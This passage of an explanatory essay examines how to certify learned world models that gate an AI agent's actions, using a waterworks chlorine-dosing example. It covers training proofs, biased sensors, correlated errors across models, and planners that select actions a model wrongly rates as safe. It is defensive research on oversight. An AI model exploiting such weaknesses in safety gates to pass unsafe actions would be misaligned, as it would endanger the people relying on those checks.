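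Current proofs also replace the processors' rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so the calculation they prove differs slightly from the one the processors carried out. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes proving randomly chosen pieces of the real calculation, using records fixed during training and taps on the network between machines. It projects a working version for the largest models in about 36 months, with training costs rising by less than 10%. The usual estimate for such proofs is an overhead of about 500,000 times, but the paper's projections count the cost of generating the proofs separately. The paper also lists thirteen unsolved problems.

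For now, a certifier of a large model has to choose between a cheap record that is reliable only if the trainer can't break the program it depends on, and a much more rigorous proof that few trainers could afford.

### A perfect record of a sensor that reads low

Neither method can establish the third claim, that the data represent the environment. Suppose the waterworks has an excellent signed log, but its chlorine sensor shows only 80% of the true concentration. The company trains a model on the pump settings and sensor readings, so the model has to learn from the readings how much chlorine each setting adds. Each unit on the pump adds 1 mg/L, but the sensor shows 0.8, so the model learns 0.8. It still learns the correct decay rate, because the sensor is wrong by the same factor at the start and end of the ten hours.

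In the hot week, the proposer suggests a pump setting of 4.5. The model predicts that the concentration will start at 3.6 mg/L and then decline. The proof that this predicted concentration stays below the ceiling of 4 mg/L is valid, so the gate lets the action through. The concentration actually starts at 4.5 mg/L.

The sensor signed every reading, the trainer used exactly the declared data, and every replay matched. Separately trained learners would all arrive at 0.8. The model would also pass a held-out test, because the plant would measure the outcome with the same sensor and get the predicted 3.6. A chemist can find the fault only by taking a sample from the tank and measuring it with a different instrument.

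The same holds for a log from an accurate sensor that covers only the winter. The log is an authentic record of cold water, but a proof that the company trained on nothing else also shows that the training data included no hot weeks. Even with representative data, a sound procedure might not produce a sound model.

Provenance is still useful to the chemist. If the record includes the sensor's calibration checks, signed by whoever made them, the certifier can refuse readings from a sensor that nobody has checked since the spring. If a check in March shows that the sensor reads low, the plant can find every model trained on readings taken since the last good check and withdraw those models from the gate.

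## Do separately trained models make separate mistakes?

A chlorine sensor that reads 20% low causes the same error in every model trained on its readings, however many teams train them. Engineers call a mistake a *common-mode error* when several models make it because they share data, methods or assumptions. The case for relying on agreement between models depends on how common these errors are. In theory, the pessimistic rule works if just one credible theory rates the risk high enough, but a town with only a handful of trained networks can't be sure that at least one of them will get each dangerous dose right.

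Suppose the town trains three models, each wrong on 1% of batches, and the gate fails only when all three are wrong together. If their errors are independent, the gate fails on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of batches, or one in a million. If a tenth of each model's errors are common to all three, it fails on at least 0.1 × 0.01 of batches, or one in a thousand. Adding more models with the same common errors would not bring the rate below that. The town needed an error rate of 1 in 100,000 for its 1,000 doses, so common errors could make up no more than about a thousandth of each model's mistakes.

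### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers met this problem with *N-version programming*, an idea from 1978 in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority answer. Its cost long confined it to safety-critical systems. Language models have now made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

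*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

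Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the tests, while about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Having the programs written at separate universities did not help much either. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, while about two would be expected if they failed independently.

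Some of the shared faults came from simple gaps in understanding. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The specification did not cause these faults, and inexperience doesn't fully explain them, since the programmer with the most experience of such systems also wrote several.

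About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson consider is that testing removes the unusual faults first and leaves the common ones. If so, a certifier who tests each model before admitting it will tend to admit models whose remaining errors are alike.

In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report that trios of these programs, voting two out of three, were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. Some trios, though, were considerably worse than some single programs, and nobody could have worked out beforehand how much agreement would help.

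### Why hard cases cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even perfectly separate teams should fail together more often than independence predicts. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. If the teams never communicate, two programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

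P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero if every input is equally hard, and positive otherwise. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

The same formula applies to trained models. Suppose storm mud affects one batch in 100 at the waterworks, and a typical model is wrong on 90% of those batches but on only 0.1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is about 1%, as before. Three such models are all wrong on 0.01 × 0.9³ of batches, or about 1 in 140. None of the models is a copy of another, and their errors on any given batch are independent, but the mud makes all three likely to fail on the same batches.

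Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that have to use different methods. If method A has difficulty θ_A and method B has θ_B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative, and then the two models fail together less often than independent models would. Suppose A fails mostly in storms and B mostly in hot weeks, each condition affects 1% of batches, and the two conditions never coincide. With the same error rates as before, both models are wrong on about 1 batch in 50,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent. So the aim should be to find models that have trouble with different batches, but separate training alone gives no reason to expect that they will.

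### What agreement among climate models proves

Philosophers of science have debated a similar question about climate models, many of which leave out the same processes and use the same simplifications. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asked whether agreement among these models shows that a prediction is likely to be true, or should at least significantly raise scientists' confidence in it. She found that none of the arguments she examined established either.

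Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, replies that agreement among models can confirm a claim even if the models are not independent. Agreement supports a claim over its denial if each model is more likely to produce the agreed result when the claim is true than when it is false, and if the models are not so similar that a shared error would explain the agreement equally well. Dethier thinks critics have given little reason to doubt that climate models meet this weak standard.

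This reply helps a gate less than it may seem. Suppose each model passes 99% of safe doses and 10% of unsafe ones. One pass multiplies the odds that a dose is safe by 0.99/0.10, or about 10. Three passes from independent models multiply the odds by about 970, but three from identical models still multiply them by only about 10. Dethier's argument shows that agreement is some evidence of safety, but the town has to know where between 10 and 970 the multiplier falls.

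Dethier also accepts that agreement between models cannot settle which of two overlapping ranges to use. If every model puts the decay rate k between 0.15 and 0.20 per hour, their agreement supports both the claim that k is below 0.25 and the claim that it is below 0.30. At the waterworks, the choice between those two limits determines whether the gate can pass any dose.

Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, defends a narrower use of agreement. When varied models share one causal factor, such as the warming effect of greenhouse gases, and all reproduce the observations, their success may support that factor. Similarly, agreement among varied waterworks models could support the claim that warm water loses chlorine faster, but it would give much less support to any particular estimate of how fast.

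### Common errors in language models

Most recent measurements of shared errors come from language models. These models were answering questions, not predicting what a physical system would do next, so the results apply to environment models only by analogy. The analogy is closest when language models write the environment model as a program.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%. Any group of test-takers would exceed chance somewhat because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but those tempting mistakes are also the kind that can get past every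 model.

Having the same developer or base architecture raised the agreement by only 2 to 8 percentage points. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes, even with different developers and architectures. This is a problem for the town, which would naturally choose the most accurate models it could get. Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, grading the others against its answers. Models weaker than the judge scored higher than they deserved, because the judge made some of the same mistakes.

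*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since every model had an equal vote, including the weakest, which scored 57.7%. The vote still beat the average model by about ten percentage points.

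A gate would require all the models to agree, and the Colombian data also provide a rough test of that rule. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. If they chose the same wrong option each time, 5 of the 100 unanimous answers were wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance of all 15 missing a given question would be less than one in a billion. Some of the five questions were flawed, including one about a document the models never received. But environment models can have the same problem when a variable that matters is missing from all their data.

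Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probabilities of 568 events with known outcomes. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. This figure is hard to interpret because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened, forecasters who picked random numbers between 40% and 60% would have errors that correlate at about 0.99. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of shared error.

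For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. The models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83. Part of this correlation came from a shared tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed that trend, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69.

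They also calculated how much a crowd of models is worth. If the errors of single answers correlate at ρ, then N answers are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For answers from different models ρ was 0.59, so 30 of them were worth 1.65 independent answers. Thirty answers from the same model were worth about 1.1. On any one question, a model's repeated answers varied independently around its typical error, much as Eckhardt and Lee assumed, and nearly all of the common error came from the questions.

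Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that each used a single model throughout, but no mixture beat the best model. Discussion helped even less. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the disagreement within a team but left the error its members shared almost unchanged, so a certifier should not count agreement among models that have seen each other's answers. Most of these models had fewer than 15 billion parameters. Larger ones may well make more similar mistakes, given what Kim and colleagues found about accuracy.

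### Common errors in learned models of weather and robots

The best evidence on learned dynamics comes from weather forecasting. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI weather models of very different designs from 30 starting dates. The models had learned largely from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a physics model. About half of the variance in their forecast errors was shared across designs after one day, and about 60% after five days. Averaging more such models would not remove the shared part.

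The shared errors may also come from the starting data. Every forecast began from the same ERA5 description of the atmosphere, and because weather is chaotic, a small error in that description grows in every forecast, even if the models' own flaws are quite separate. The starting data is a less convincing explanation for the result on extremes. Garg and colleagues argue mathematically that all models of this type underestimate record-breaking events, and that the underestimate grows with the margin by which the event breaks the record. They found the same pattern in actual heatwaves and cold spells. For the same reason, waterworks models trained on mild summers could all underestimate chlorine loss in a record hot week.

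ERA5 is also the usual standard for judging forecasts, so every model can learn an error in it that the test then misses. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) reports an error in ERA5's temperatures near the ground, found using GraphCast, one of the ten weather models that Garg and colleagues ran. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) repeated part of its evaluation with a weather service's own analyses instead of ERA5 and got broadly similar results, but those analyses also rely partly on models.

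In robotics, separate training has a measurable benefit. Singh audited a network for a four-legged robot that makes five predictions from shared layers, and their spread was far too narrow. Five networks that shared only their data were about twice as well calibrated, though still much too confident. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a companion study of the network Singh audited, found that a wider spread still went with greater error, even among predictions from the same episode and equally far ahead.

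Disagreement between models may not track their error far from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compared five copies of one model that differed only in their random starting points. Disagreement and error had a correlation of 0.68 when the actions resembled those in training, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. This weakens the main reason for using agreement in a gate, which was that models would disagree about situations missing from the records. These five did not reliably do so, though they were as similar as separately trained models can be.

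*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) shows that using several models does not guarantee safer behaviour. In a simulated navigation task, agents that planned with a group of models collided in 36% to 40% of episodes, while agents with a single recurrent network collided in 10% to 14%. The recurrent network predicted better than the group, but prediction accuracy alone does not explain the difference, because agents with another single model that predicted worse than the group collided in only 12% to 16% of episodes. The comparison does not isolate the effect of errors that the models in the group share.

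### Ways to make the mistakes differ

Changing only the random starting point costs least and probably achieves least, as the Fermi answers and the *Intervention Gap* results suggest.

Models of different classes can still share much of their error. The ten weather models include graph networks, transformers and networks that represent the atmosphere as waves on a sphere, yet they had half of their error in common. Garg and colleagues conclude that the data and the training objective currently matter more than the architecture. They cite an experiment in which changing only GraphCast's objective improved the finest detail it could resolve from 1,250 km to 160 km. So the town might get more variety by training one model for low average error and another to catch batches that fall below the floor. That is a guess, since sharper forecasts don't show that joint errors became rarer.

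Different data should help most when they fill a gap that the other models share. A model trained in a town with hot summers would cover conditions missing from the winter records, but it would have learned about a different river. Direct evidence is scarce, partly because so many weather models depend on the same reconstruction.

Using different kinds of sensors guards against faults that enter the data before training. Littlewood and colleagues describe aircraft that measure speed or altitude with instruments based on different physical principles. The waterworks could train one model on readings from an electrochemical probe and another on those from a device that adds a reagent and measures the resulting colour. Both models would learn 0.8 only if both instruments read low by the same factor. The argument is strong, but nobody seems to have measured how much this reduces joint errors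 in learned models.

Using separate teams helps less than their independence suggests, as the two universities showed. Organisations can also require each team to use different methods, as Airbus did for the flight controls of the A320. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping teams apart would have limited communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps guard against mistakes in the requirements. At the waterworks, a rule that kept the modelling teams apart could also keep them from talking to the chemist who knows about the mud.

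Correcting the models afterwards has limits too. Fortuna and Bertalanič recalibrated their models using questions with known answers, which removed the overall bias but not the errors specific to each question.

### An experiment that could settle it

Knight and Leveson's experiment would be much easier to run with learned models than it was with students. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate θ(x) for a new project, because doing so requires many independently written programs. A small environment model takes minutes to train, so a research group could train dozens and measure θ(x) as the share of models that are wrong on each batch.

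Ten of the models might differ only in their random starting points. The models in each further group of ten would also differ in one other respect, either the data, the sensors, the model class or the team. The researchers would then freeze all the models and test them on the same fresh batches, including some with hot water, storm mud or unusual doses. They would measure the outcomes with an instrument that had supplied none of the training data, so that the same sensor fault could not affect both training and testing. For each kind of condition, they would record how often several models classify the same unsafe dose as safe.

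If three models are each wrong on 1% of batches but never wrong together in 3,000 independent trials, the 3/N rule implies that shared errors probably make up no more than about a tenth of each model's errors. Showing a joint error rate below 1 in 100,000 would be as hard as showing that rate for a single model. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required reliability is very high. The experiment could therefore quickly show that agreement between the models is worthless as evidence, but it could support only moderate claims that their agreement is reliable.

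No one appears to have published such a test for environment models. If models with different data and sensors were wrong together about as rarely as independence predicts, the town could give their agreement substantial weight, at least down to the rates the test covered. If they were wrong together as often as models that differ only in their starting points, the gate should treat their agreement as a single model's prediction.

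## Does a good test score hold for the actions a planner picks?

If agreement between models adds little, the town must rely on the test record of a single model. Suppose that model has predicted 3,000 held-out batches without an error, enough by the 3/N rule to support an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000. Human operators chose the doses for those batches, but once the gate is in use, a *planner* will choose them. A planner is any process that searches over actions and picks the one the model scores best. The case for held-out testing depends on the error rate staying about the same after this change. It will probably rise, because a search for the best-scored action also finds actions the model overrates.

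### Picking the best score selects for error

Suppose the proposer's task is to save chlorine. Under the winter model the decay rate k is at most 0.10, so the smallest dose it can prove safe is 0.2 × e, or about 0.54 mg/L. If k is 0.11 one day, the operators' usual dose of 1 mg/L still leaves 0.33 mg/L after ten hours, but the proposer's dose leaves only 0.18, below the floor of 0.2. The model's error is the same in both cases, but the proposer's dose lacks the spare chlorine that made the error harmless.

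Search can also raise the error rate itself. Suppose the proposer compares 10,000 combinations of dose, flow rate and mixing speed every hour, and the model is right about all but one. That one uses hardly any chlorine, but the model predicts that it is safe. A test on 3,000 randomly chosen combinations has at least a 70% chance of missing it. The proposer picks it every hour because it looks like the cheapest safe option. This can happen even if the proposer has no ill intent and doesn't know about the model's flaws.

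Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The average disappointment grows with the number of options, to about 1.5 with 10, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

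The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ more. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, and the true values vary three times as much as the errors, only about a tenth of the chosen option's apparent lead over the average is error. If they vary equally, half of the lead is error. So a planner may do well with a model whose errors are small compared with the real differences between actions, but badly if the model makes very large errors on a few untried actions.

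### What happens when planners search longer

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often plans succeed as a planner keeps optimizing them against published environment models for simulated tasks. In one task, the agent has to get through a door in a wall. The planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new sequences around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. They carried out the planner's current plan after every round. That plan succeeded on 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The plan from round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that some plan along the way had solved.

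Longer search did not always do this much damage. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

The model's predicted cost was little better than guessing at telling failed plans from successful ones. Given one of each, it would identify the failed plan 51% of the time on the wall task and 55% of the time on a cube-moving task. Restricting the planner to the range of actions in the training data helped on the wall task but not on the cube task, where nearly all the actions were already in range and the problem was how the planner combined them.

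A separate check by Tian and colleagues worked better. They trained a small network to infer the agent's action from two successive states, and penalised plans whose actions did not match those inferred from the predicted states. Success on the wall task after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%. The bad plans on that task had exploited position labels in the published training data that disagreed with the images. Better records of the data might have exposed this fault.

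Other results are mixed. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports that harder search lowered the true return on all but one simulated robot task, but the fault was in a learned score for outcomes, not in the predicted dynamics. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that every planner overestimated its return by about the same amount, and found no evidence that the stronger optimiser exploited the model more than simple sampling did.

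*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks at least one policy above a better one. It proves that when the set of policies is large enough, essentially every model is exploitable unless it ranks all of them correctly or rates them all the same. But the theorem only establishes that a misranked pair exists. The two policies may be almost equally good, and a planner may never come across them, so the harm a planner does with a given model has to be measured.

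### Faults that past records cannot reveal

It may be impossible to tell from the plant's ordinary records whether a good test score holds for the actions a planner picks. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that when a plan turns out badly, records of past actions cannot always show whether the model or the planner's decision rule caused the loss.

Their proof uses a simple example, adapted here to the waterworks. Suppose the proposer compares only a low dose and a medium one. The model predicts that both will fail, and the proposer breaks the tie by picking the low dose, which does fail. A high dose would have worked, but the proposer never considers it. If the medium dose would also have worked, the fault is in the model, because a correct model would have led the proposer to choose that dose. If the medium dose would have failed, the fault is in the proposer's narrow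 search. The records contain only failed low doses, so they look the same in both cases, however long they are kept. With only these records, the best anyone can do is split the blame evenly, which may be wrong by half the loss.

The model in this example is right about every dose in the records, so it would score perfectly on a held-out test drawn from them. Trying the medium dose repeatedly would show where the fault lies. In 400 simulated pairs of worlds that differed in one untried action, targeted trials raised the accuracy of the diagnosis from 50% to 100%.

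A low average error doesn't guarantee good choices either. Suppose two doses succeed with probability 50% and 49.5%, and the model predicts 50% and 50.5%. It is off by only one percentage point on one dose, but it ranks them in the wrong order. Zhu and colleagues show that this can happen however small the error is. A reversed ranking need not be serious, since choosing the worse dose here lowers the chance of success by only half a percentage point, but small losses can add up over a long plan.

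Conversely, a model can be completely wrong about something without affecting any decision. A model that always mispredicts the colour of the water but gets the chlorine right will rank every dose correctly, yet it would score badly on a test that averages over everything it predicts.

### A certificate for one decision

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the certifier should certify a particular use of the model and not the model as a whole. A use here is a comparison between a proposed behaviour and a reference behaviour, such as the plant's default dose. The gate accepts the proposal only if

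S − B − ξ > 0,

where S is the estimated advantage over the reference according to the model, B is a bound on how far the model's errors could distort that advantage, and ξ allows for the error in estimating S from a limited number of simulated runs. The rule takes the comparison with the default from the 2014 design and adds a margin for the model being wrong. If the proposal fails, the gate keeps the reference, and the certifier can collect more evidence about that comparison.

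B depends heavily on how far ahead the plan looks. Suppose a plan has H steps, each reward is between 0 and R, and the model knows the rewards exactly. Let ε be the transition error, meaning that in every situation and for every action, the model's probability for any set of next states is within ε of the truth. Then the predicted value of a plan is off by at most

½ × H × (H − 1) × R × ε.

With 10 steps, rewards up to 1 and a transition error of 0.01, the error in expected total reward is at most 0.45. At each step there is at most a 1% chance that the model diverges from the world. If it diverges after the first step, the nine remaining rewards may be wrong. After the second step, eight may be wrong, and so on down to one, which gives 0.01 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 0.45.

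Such a plan can earn at most 10, so an error of 0.45 may be tolerable. But the model can both overrate the proposal and underrate the reference, so the bound on the error in their difference is 0.90. The bound also grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With 100 steps and the same transition error, the estimated value of a single plan can be off by 49.5 out of 100, so practically no proposal could pass.

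The ε in this formula must be a bound that holds for every situation and action. A held-out test gives an average over the actions people took, so it does not supply ε. Zhu and colleagues warn that the certifier cannot simply reuse an old certificate when a plan includes an action missing from the validation data.

Testing every action in every situation could supply the bound, but it takes many trials. For a toy world with 16 situations and four actions, their formula requires about 98,000 trials of each of the 64 combinations, more than six million in total, to establish a transition error of 0.01 with 95% confidence. The resulting bound holds for all actions at once, so it stays valid however extensively the planner searches, and the certifier can reuse it. In a smaller simulated example that needed less precision, one audit of 664 trials covered 200 later decisions, while testing each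 decision separately would have taken 350,400 trials.

In other simulated worlds, accepting every proposal that looked better than the reference did harm in 5.1% of 11,520 cases. Requiring the extra margin reduced this to 0.3%. But with few trials, the strictest version of the certificate rejected every proposal.

### Tool calls with and without the check

Zhu and colleagues also tried the rule on language-model agents that use software tools. After the agent writes a tool call, the environment model Qwen-AgentWorld suggests a revised call and predicts whether it would do better. All the rules compared were applied to the same suggestions and differed only in which ones they accepted. The table gives the share of tasks completed on the BFCL v4 benchmark and the average across three benchmarks.

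| Revisions accepted | Llama agent, BFCL v4 | Llama agent, average | Qwen agent, BFCL v4 | Qwen agent, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 63.5% | 76.4% | 74.0% |
| All | 22.5% | 50.8% | 21.9% | 50.7% |
| Those with a predicted advantage | 65.4% | 84.6% | 67.8% | 85.8% |
| Those that pass the Dual-Frontier rule | 78.1% | 91.6% | 79.4% | 92.0% |

Relying on the model unconditionally cut success on BFCL v4 by about two thirds or more. Most of the average improvement came from accepting only revisions with a predicted advantage, and the allowances for error added another six or seven percentage points. The allowances mattered more on BFCL v4, because without them both agents still did worse than with no environment model.

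This is encouraging evidence for certifying uses, but it isn't strong enough to justify a gate. Zhu and colleagues set the error bound with a fifth of the requests from each benchmark, so the remaining requests were of the same kind as those used to set it. They do not claim a formal certificate for these experiments. Their measure of the remaining risk among accepted revisions, which runs from 0 to 100%, was still 28% for the Llama agent and 18% for the Qwen agent.

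### Certifying a model piece by piece

Certifying every comparison would be a lot of work at one dose an hour. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead certify individual transitions, such as "opening this door succeeds 80% of the time". They prove that an imperfect agent of the kind they study cannot keep any fixed guarantee on all goals as the goals get longer, and argue that certifiers should look for the parts of the world the agent understands.

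Their procedure estimates the probability an agent implicitly gives to a transition by offering the agent a choice of goals. For example, the agent may aim for exactly 79 successes in 99 attempts or for exactly 80. Exactly 80 is more likely only if each attempt has a success probability above 0.80. The certifier shifts both numbers until the agent's preference switches, which locates the implied probability to within about 0.01. If the implied probability agrees with the true one, the certifier admits that transition. With 100 attempts and an agent that achieves at least 99% of the best possible success rate on these goals, the implied probability is wrong by at most about 0.008.

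Lu and colleagues tested this in a maze with 625 cells. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently found a nearly optimal route to both. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it wandered and often got stuck in loops.

The weakness is that the certifier must already know the true probability or have a trusted estimate of it. Lu and colleagues therefore describe their certificate as a limited audit, valid for transitions that someone can check in a trusted testbed.

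The waterworks could use the idea without having to choose goals, because its certifier can read the model's predictions directly. The certificate would list the combinations of dose, temperature and flow for which engineers have compared predictions with measurements. The gate would reject any plan with a step outside that list, and the plant would use its default dose instead of relying on a prediction that may be wrong. If the list is short, the plant will use the default much of the time.

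### Accurate predictions and poor decisions

A model can also predict very well and still be the wrong one to plan with. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) trained video models on recordings of a simulated robot pushing blocks on a table. For each possible push, a model generates a video of the result, and the planner prefers pushes whose videos end closer to the target. The researchers measured *regret*, which is 0 for the best available push and averages 1 for a random one.

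They certified decisions much as Zhu and colleagues did, by subtracting an allowance from the predicted advantage. The allowance grows with the model's error and with the distance between the planner's choices and the actions in the training data. The 22% of decisions that passed had a regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for the rest. When they instead selected 22% of decisions by a standard measure of image quality, the selected decisions had a higher regret (0.49) than the others (0.26).

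Comparing whole models gave the same result. On held-out recordings of actions the robot had taken, the standard model produced more realistic videos than the version Kim and colleagues had corrected for planning, but its regret was 3.1 times as high. A certifier who judged the models by realism on those recordings would have picked the wrong one. Part of the problem is the measure, since testing where the block ends up would be more relevant than testing how the video looks.

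In the orbit study, the test did measure exactly what the model was supposed to predict. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. On held-out systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it a little more to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which follows from the masses and the distance by Newton's law. The force predictions were poor. When a program searched for the formula that best described them, it found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison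 model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

A model can predict an undisturbed orbit by continuing the curve, but to predict the effect of an action, such as firing a spacecraft's engine, it has to get the forces right. Vafa and colleagues did not test actions, and the model's poor force predictions after further training are only indirect evidence of how it would handle them. Still, their study shows that a model can score high on held-out data without having learned the mechanism a planner would need.

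This failure isn't inevitable. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks on a simpler version of the problem. A network given only the last two positions represented the forces almost perfectly, while one given the last 100 represented the shape of the elliptical orbit instead. The second network made more accurate predictions on held-out data because it was less sensitive to noise, so a certifier choosing by test score would reject the network that had learned the forces. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force-based network could handle situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

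### Experiments on the untried actions

Supporters of held-out testing can answer this by trying the missing actions, and there is good evidence that this works. When almost all the training clips showed the robot's default action, Kim and colleagues collected 300 new clips of the missing actions and cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29. The choice of clips mattered. In a side-by-side comparison, targeted clips gave a regret of 0.30, compared with 0.34 for 300 clips of whatever the model ranked best and 0.38 for 300 more clips of the robot's usual behaviour. Without new data, letting the planner consider more candidate actions did not help.

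*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes a related remedy, repeatedly retraining the model on the action sequences the planner produces. This corrects the model's errors on the sequences the planner currently picks, but the certifier has to test each retrained version again.

The bigger difficulty is that the untried actions may be the dangerous ones. A bad push of a simulated block does no harm. At a waterworks, some doses are missing from the records because the operators had good reason to avoid them, and the town can't send out 3,000 batches of badly dosed water to test the model's predictions. It can test those doses in beakers or a small pilot tank if the chemists are confident that these behave like the real one. A model of a national economy can't be tested this way because there is no pilot version of the economy.

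Sometimes prior knowledge lets the certifier test untried actions safely. Suppose a dose of 3 mg/L leaves 0.5 mg/L after ten hours. If a chemist can vouch that cutting the dose by 0.2 mg/L lowers the final concentration by at most 0.2 mg/L, then under the same conditions a dose of 2.8 mg/L must leave at least 0.3 mg/L, and the plant can safely try it. The new measurement shows how much further the plant can lower the dose. Every step beyond the records needs human scientific review, and testing stops where chemists can't provide such a bound.

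### Testing the planner's own plans

A certifier could settle the disagreement for a given model by testing the plans the planner actually produces. The certifier would freeze the model and run the planner with different amounts of search, say 10, 1,000 and 100,000 candidates per decision. The next step would be to carry out the plans that pass the gate, in a setting where failures do no harm, and compare their failure rate with the model's failure rate on ordinary held-out actions. The test score would hold for the planner's choices if the two rates stayed close as the number of candidates grew, but it would be of little use for the gate if the planner's failure rate climbed.

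Tian and colleagues suggest that about 50 problems are enough for a first look with their version of this test, which executes the plan after every round of search. But they measured whether plans reached a goal, not whether plans that a gate had proved safe stayed safe. Fifty problems would also reveal only large effects. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 approved plans fail, the certifier would again need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

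Even a test that found no problems would apply only to planners that search in the same way and no more extensively. If a certificate is based on one planner's plans, that planner becomes part of the trusted base, and the certificate lapses when the planner changes.

To avoid having to trust the planner, the certifier needs evidence about every action the gate could pass, which is feasible if there are few of them. Suppose the gate allows only doses from 1 to 3 mg/L in steps of 0.1. That makes 21 doses, and 3,000 clean trials of each would take 63,000 batches, or about seven years at one an hour. Using several pilot tanks would make this much faster. No planner could then get an untested dose through the gate, but it could still choose a tested one on a day when the water was unlike any in the tests.

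## Does learning only move the trusted base?

Testing all 21 doses removes the planner from the trusted base but adds the assumption that the water on any given day resembles the water in the tests. Sceptics expect every certificate to rely on an assumption like this. They argue that the gate replaces trust in the agent with trust in a model, the certifier replaces that with trust in training data or a test, and nobody gets a guarantee about the river.

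### The sceptics' case

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the popular random-input software testing tool Hypothesis, makes the objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He tells people who offer a model, a specification and a verifier that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". They still have to convince him that the model matches the real world well enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen. He likes formal proof and wants it to be one of the methods people use, but thinks its supporters overclaim.

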